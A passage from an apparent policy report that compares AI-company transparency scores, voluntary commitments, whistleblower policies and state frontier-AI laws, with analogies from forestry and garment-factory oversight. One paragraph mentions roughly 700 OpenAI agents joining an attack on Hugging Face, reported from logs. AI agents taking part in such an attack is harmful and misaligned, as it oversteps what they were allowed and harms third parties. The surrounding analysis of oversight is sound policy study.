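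The study offers much stronger evidence on how the initiatives work than on what they achieve. It found little evidence that they protected people, but few researchers had compared similar places with and without an initiative, so a benefit could have gone unmeasured. An initiative's written rules also don't reliably show how well it works in practice.

### Research that found benefits

In *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* (2024), Zwerts and colleagues used 474 camera traps to compare 14 logging areas in Gabon and the Republic of Congo, half of them certified by the FSC. Mammals appeared about 1.5 times as often in the certified areas, and the difference was larger for big animals, which hunters prefer. A plausible cause is that certified companies have to close old logging roads and control hunting. Certification was not random, and better-run companies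 may be more likely to seek it, but the researchers chose areas that were otherwise similar.

Counting elephants also shows whether the rules changed conditions in the forest, which a company's policies can't show. Outsiders can count fewer outcomes in AI, but they could record how often a company met a promised deadline or reported an incident.

The Bangladesh Accord comes from a field closer to MSI Integrity's concerns. Clothing brands and trade unions signed it in 2013, after the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. They had equal votes on its steering committee, which had a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. Factories could not choose their inspectors, because the Accord used its own engineers. They inspected more than 1,600 factories, and the Accord published the results. The factories eventually repaired most of the safety problems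 found in the first inspections.

Under a binding contract, the brands had to stop buying from factories that refused repairs, and the unions could take a brand to arbitration if it broke its promises. One brand paid $2.3 million in 2018 to settle such a case. Companies accepted these terms after a disaster that customers around the world had seen, which fits Yoshino's prediction that AI companies will also wait for a disaster before accepting such terms.

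*Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (Boudreau, 2024) reports a randomised experiment with a separate alliance of 29 clothing companies and 84 of their suppliers in Bangladesh. The companies enforced a legal requirement for worker safety committees at some factories before others. Enforcement improved compliance and produced small gains in safety. The result is evidence that pressure from buyers helps, but unions had no equal vote in this alliance, so the experiment did not test whether giving them one would help too.

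Workers' representatives rely to some extent on buyers to make factories follow rules, but without those representatives, buyers may choose rules that mainly protect their brands. Large customers of AI companies could make purchases conditional on an outside assessment, as the clothing brands did with their suppliers. The European Commission has a stronger version of this power, because the AI Act lets it restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market.

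## Whether oversight makes companies more open: measurements and legal duties

Researchers have scored AI companies' disclosures, but no one has repeated the Gujarat experiment by randomly assigning overseers to some of the companies and comparing what they disclose. Researchers can use the scores to identify the more open companies and track changes, but the scores are weaker evidence of what made a company open. Since January 2026, California law has required some disclosures that used to be voluntary.

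### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A team based at Stanford University has published this index since 2023. It covers developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other AI products depend. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has 100 yes-or-no questions about each company and its main model, and a company gets a point for each adequate disclosure. Thirty-four questions concern what went into the model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 36 concern how the company distributes it and how people use it. Two team members score each answer separately and then settle any disagreement. Companies see the draft scores and can respond, often by disclosing more.

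| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public material that the team found |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that the companies wrote |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven reports by companies, six by the team |

Companies' openness scores rose sharply in 2024 and lost most of that gain in 2025, but the method changed both times. In 2024 companies could include previously unpublished information in their reports, which explains much of the rise. In 2025 the team replaced or rewrote 91 of the 100 questions, made some of them stricter, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged about 54 that year, and the others averaged 25. For the others, the team could find only published information, and companies that decline to write a report may be more secretive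 anyway.

Some of the decline was real, since seven of the nine companies that the team scored in both 2024 and 2025 lost points. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data it trained on, and Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Mistral dropped from 55 points to 18. IBM rose from 64 to 95, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72. xAI and the image generator Midjourney scored lowest in 2025, with 14 points each.

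Six companies appear in all three editions:

| Company | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 31 |

The index has made companies more open. In 2024, companies published new information on an average of nearly 17 questions each because the index team had asked for it. In 2025, discussing draft scores with companies raised the average score by almost 10 points. The team also credits the index with some new disclosures about how companies protect their models from theft, which most had not discussed publicly. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between companies, because the disclosures followed the team's requests. But companies can decline to take part. Fourteen wrote reports in 2024 and only seven did in 2025, and one that refused said its team was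 too busy.

### Conflicts of interest in the index

Few of the 100 questions are relevant to conflicts of interest. One is whether an internal or external body reviews important issues before a model's release, so a company could earn the point with a committee of its own managers. Others cover whistleblower protection, the risk levels at which the company would hold a model back, and which outsiders tested the model. Another covers how the company divides computing power among its teams, which could show how much goes to safety work. No question covers who elects the directors, what executives own, who pays the evaluators or what the company removed from their reports, so a company could score 100 and still have a severe conflict of interest.

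The answers do suggest that companies disclose what suits them. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their model's abilities in 2025, but only four published the results of pre-release risk tests when the model came out. Only five named the outsiders they had hired to assess risks. Wan and colleagues point out that good results on ability help sell a model, while results on risk could invite lawsuits.

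Customers may also affect openness. The four companies that sell their models mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for those that serve both businesses and consumers. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks, so it has a reason to ask about the training data. But such customers don't always get answers, as Amazon's score of 39 shows.

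The Stanford group that hosts the index has partnerships with Google and IBM, and IBM scored highest, with 95 points. Klyman, one of the index's authors, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team states that the scores were final by then, that Klyman did no further work on the project and that the partnerships did not affect the results. It also publishes the companies' reports, so readers can check IBM's score answer by answer. IBM followed the team's sample answers closely and copied their format in almost every reply. This made its disclosures easy to compare, but it also shows that a company can learn to write answers that satisfy a scorer.

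### The 2023 promises to the White House

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined the following year. The companies promised, among other things, to let outsiders test their models, protect them from theft and report on safety. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for proof in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024.

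The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The companies averaged only 17% on protecting models from theft, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Their highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated images and sound, partly because companies without models that generate these passed automatically.

A company could score zero on a commitment it had kept, because only one of the eight commitments was to report publicly. For example, it could have excellent security and say nothing about it. A point is also weak evidence that a company kept its promise. Meta got credit for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The commitments were so vague that the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter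 of the answers.

The study also cannot show whether the promises changed anything. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies publish a progress report within six months of making such promises. Such reports would be equally useful for the White House accord of 2026. Two of the study's four authors also work on the transparency index, and the two projects use similar methods, so both are likely to miss the same things.

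### Grades for governance and whistleblowing

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) takes a broader approach. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published it in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. In governance and accountability, it got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+. Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai all failed.

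The governance grade covers a company's legal structure and how it treats whistleblowers. The institute rated whistleblowing policies on 29 points, each from 0 to 10. Some of these matter especially to outside overseers:

| What the policy provides | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for reporting breaches of safety commitments | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Protection for reporting AI risks to outside safety bodies and regulators | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
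| Protection for reporting deception of evaluators, regulators or the public | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Protection for going to the media when other channels fail | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| A separate channel for complaints about senior executives | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A year of checks for retaliation afterwards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all 29 points | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |

OpenAI scored zero for reports to outside safety bodies about two months before it dismissed researchers who had worked with METR. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were about speaking out, but with a clearer policy, staff would at least have known what they could safely discuss. Google's high scores are based partly on its answers to the institute's survey. The institute published those answers, but Google has not published its full policy, so outsiders cannot compare the two.

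A company with a good policy can also have a bad record. Meta obtained an emergency ruling that stops a former director from promoting a critical memoir, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba fell short of their policies too. But some of the evidence consists of disputed allegations, and a judge dismissed one Google employee's whistleblowing claim.

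*Call on AI Companies Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies* explains why internal reporting channels matter even when the law protects people who report externally. Three quarters of those who received awards from the US financial regulator's whistleblower programme had first tried to raise the problem at work. The share of all whistleblowers who start internally may be higher, because this figure leaves out people whose employers fixed the problem.

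The grades have several weaknesses. Reviewers chose how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and not all of them graded every area. The institute acknowledges that it must assume companies' official reports are truthful. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that only five of the nine companies completed its survey. The evidence on Anthropic's trust was also out of date, because it repeated a description from summer 2025, before the trust's directors gained and then lost their majority.

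The institute has interests of its own. Its largest gift came from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, was an early donor, but xAI's failing grade gives no sign that his money helped it. The institute's policy goals are more likely to affect the results, since one of its 37 measures is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

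### Companies with and without an outside body

These scores can establish little about oversight, as a simple comparison shows. A trust has the right to elect most of Anthropic's directors, and a nonprofit appoints all of OpenAI's. The institute graded nine companies and lists no such arrangement at the other seven. Eight of the nine also have a score in the 2025 transparency index.

| Group | Companies and scores | Average |
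|---|---|---|
| Outside body with control rights | Anthropic 46, OpenAI 35 | 40.5 |
| No such body | Google 41, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26, Mistral 18, xAI 14 | 27.0 |
| No such body, with the index's other five companies added | The six above, plus IBM 95, Writer 72, AI21 Labs 66, Amazon 39, Midjourney 14 | 40.7 |

Among the eight, companies with an outside body score 13.5 points higher. But of the 28 possible pairs of these companies, two average at least 40.5, so chance alone could produce such a gap. Adding the other five companies, none of which is known to have a controlling trust or nonprofit parent, removes the gap. The result depends on which companies are included and on what counts as oversight. Meta, for example, has an Oversight Board, but it rules on posts rather than models.

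Even a large and consistent gap would have more than one possible explanation. Founders who care about openness may both publish more and set up a trust, in which case the trust would not be the cause. The European code of practice is a similar case. Companies that signed it scored 11 points higher in the 2025 index than those that didn't, or about four points higher with IBM excluded. But the code appeared only midway through the scoring, and Wan and colleagues believe it had not yet affected transparency, so the gap must have come mostly from other differences between the companies that signed and those that didn't.

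Following one company over time avoids some of these problems. OpenAI had a nonprofit parent throughout 2023 to 2025, and its score still fell by 13 points, although it might have fallen further without the parent. Anthropic's score rose by 10 points over the same period, but its trust had not yet chosen a majority of the board. Public disclosure was not the main task of either company's overseers, so low scores don't show that they failed at their work.

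The institute's governance grades are even less suitable for this comparison. Companies get credit for having an unusual structure, so a company with a trust will tend to get a better grade whether or not the trust changes anything. On information sharing, which is closer to what the public sees, OpenAI, with a nonprofit parent, and Google DeepMind, without one, both got a B-.

Tracing individual disclosures gives better evidence. The public knows about the roughly 700 OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face because outsiders studied the logs and had permission to publish. The Oversight Board's rulings also contain explanations that Meta would have had little reason to publish on its own. These cases show that overseers can bring out information that would probably have stayed private, but not how much remains hidden.

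### Three state laws

Companies can leave a voluntary arrangement, as seven did when they stopped writing reports for the transparency index. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 make some of the same disclosures mandatory.

SB 53 applies to developers whose models pass a threshold of computing power, and places its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in revenue. MultiState (2025) describes the law's focus as catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. A large developer must publish a safety framework and update it every year. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* adds that the framework must describe the developer's risk thresholds, governance and use of outside assessors. Before releasing a new model, the developer must publish a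 report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks.

New York's law has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A developer that discovered a critical incident on March 1 would have to tell New York by March 4 and California by March 16. The Illinois law is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, as Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

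| Law | In force | Main duties | Whistleblower clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a framework and a report on each new model; report incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Protection for reports to authorities; anonymous internal channel |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | None in the Future of Life Institute's comparison |
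| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Yearly independent audit | Much the same as California's |

Both sets of whistleblower clauses protect certain employees who tell the authorities that their company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Companies must also let these employees raise such concerns anonymously and must update them monthly on the investigation. This is more than most companies offered voluntarily. But according to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the clauses cover reports to authorities and within the company, so an engineer who took the same concern to METR might have no protection.

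California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, and New York can fine it up to $1 million for a first violation. In the earlier hypothetical example, the company expected to gain $150 million from releasing its model. If leaving a bad result out of its published report would protect the release, a $1 million fine would do little to deter it. The law would deter the company more by making it fear lawsuits and lost customers if the omission came out, but that again depends on someone inside being willing to report it.

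### SB 53's first year

The clearest result so far is in companies' published documents. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published and updated their safety frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute found them more detailed than before as American and European deadlines approached. It also found that some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. Most of these companies had frameworks before the law, so the law accounts for at most some of the added detail.

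The law's influence on whistleblowing is easier to trace. Meta told the institute that it was developing a way for staff to report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk, which is almost exactly the wording of SB 53. Anthropic had also published its whistleblowing policy by early 2026, but it might have done so without the law, because campaigners had been asking for this and Anthropic had publicly supported SB 53 before it passed.

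There is no public count of incidents yet. Starting in 2027, the California office that receives the reports must publish an annual summary that leaves out the details of individual companies. A report need only contain the incident's date, a short description, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to Counsel Stack. Developers also send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries partly fill a gap in the private agreements, since Transluce cannot publish its results on OpenAI's internal models. But only officials who need the information can read them, so the public is no better informed.

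During the same months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. SB 53 may encourage this, because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, and a modest promise is harder to break. Anthropic dropped its promise less than two months after the law took effect, but it cited competition as the reason, and no public evidence links that decision to the law.

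### The case against mandates

If writing and checking reports cost $5 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 1% of it, while a startup with $10 million would spend half. The revenue thresholds protect startups from this expense, but they also mean lighter rules for a small company that builds a dangerous model. Large developers operate in all three states, so they will have to meet three sets of definitions and deadlines, though they can reuse much of the material.

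Disclosure can also reveal secrets. Google said in its response to the transparency index that exact figures for computing power, combined with other details of a model, could help competitors and criminals work out how it was built. IBM disclosed the same kind of figures without apparent harm, but its model cost about $10 million to develop and gave rivals less to copy. Companies have better reason to keep security details private than to hide who oversees them. The three laws don't require companies to publish most of the figures Google described, and California's confidential channel reduces some of the remaining risk. However, a state office that stores several developers' risk assessments would be an attractive target for thieves.

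The harder problem is that companies may comply only in form. A law cannot easily require that a company's framework be good, and the company's lawyers will learn which phrases satisfy the regulator, much as IBM learned the index's format. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute warned that the new laws will matter only if governments enforce them rigorously. Illinois's audits could help, because an auditor can compare what a company wrote with what it did. If the companies choose and pay those auditors, as Gujarat's plants did, the audits may mostly confirm what the companies have already published.
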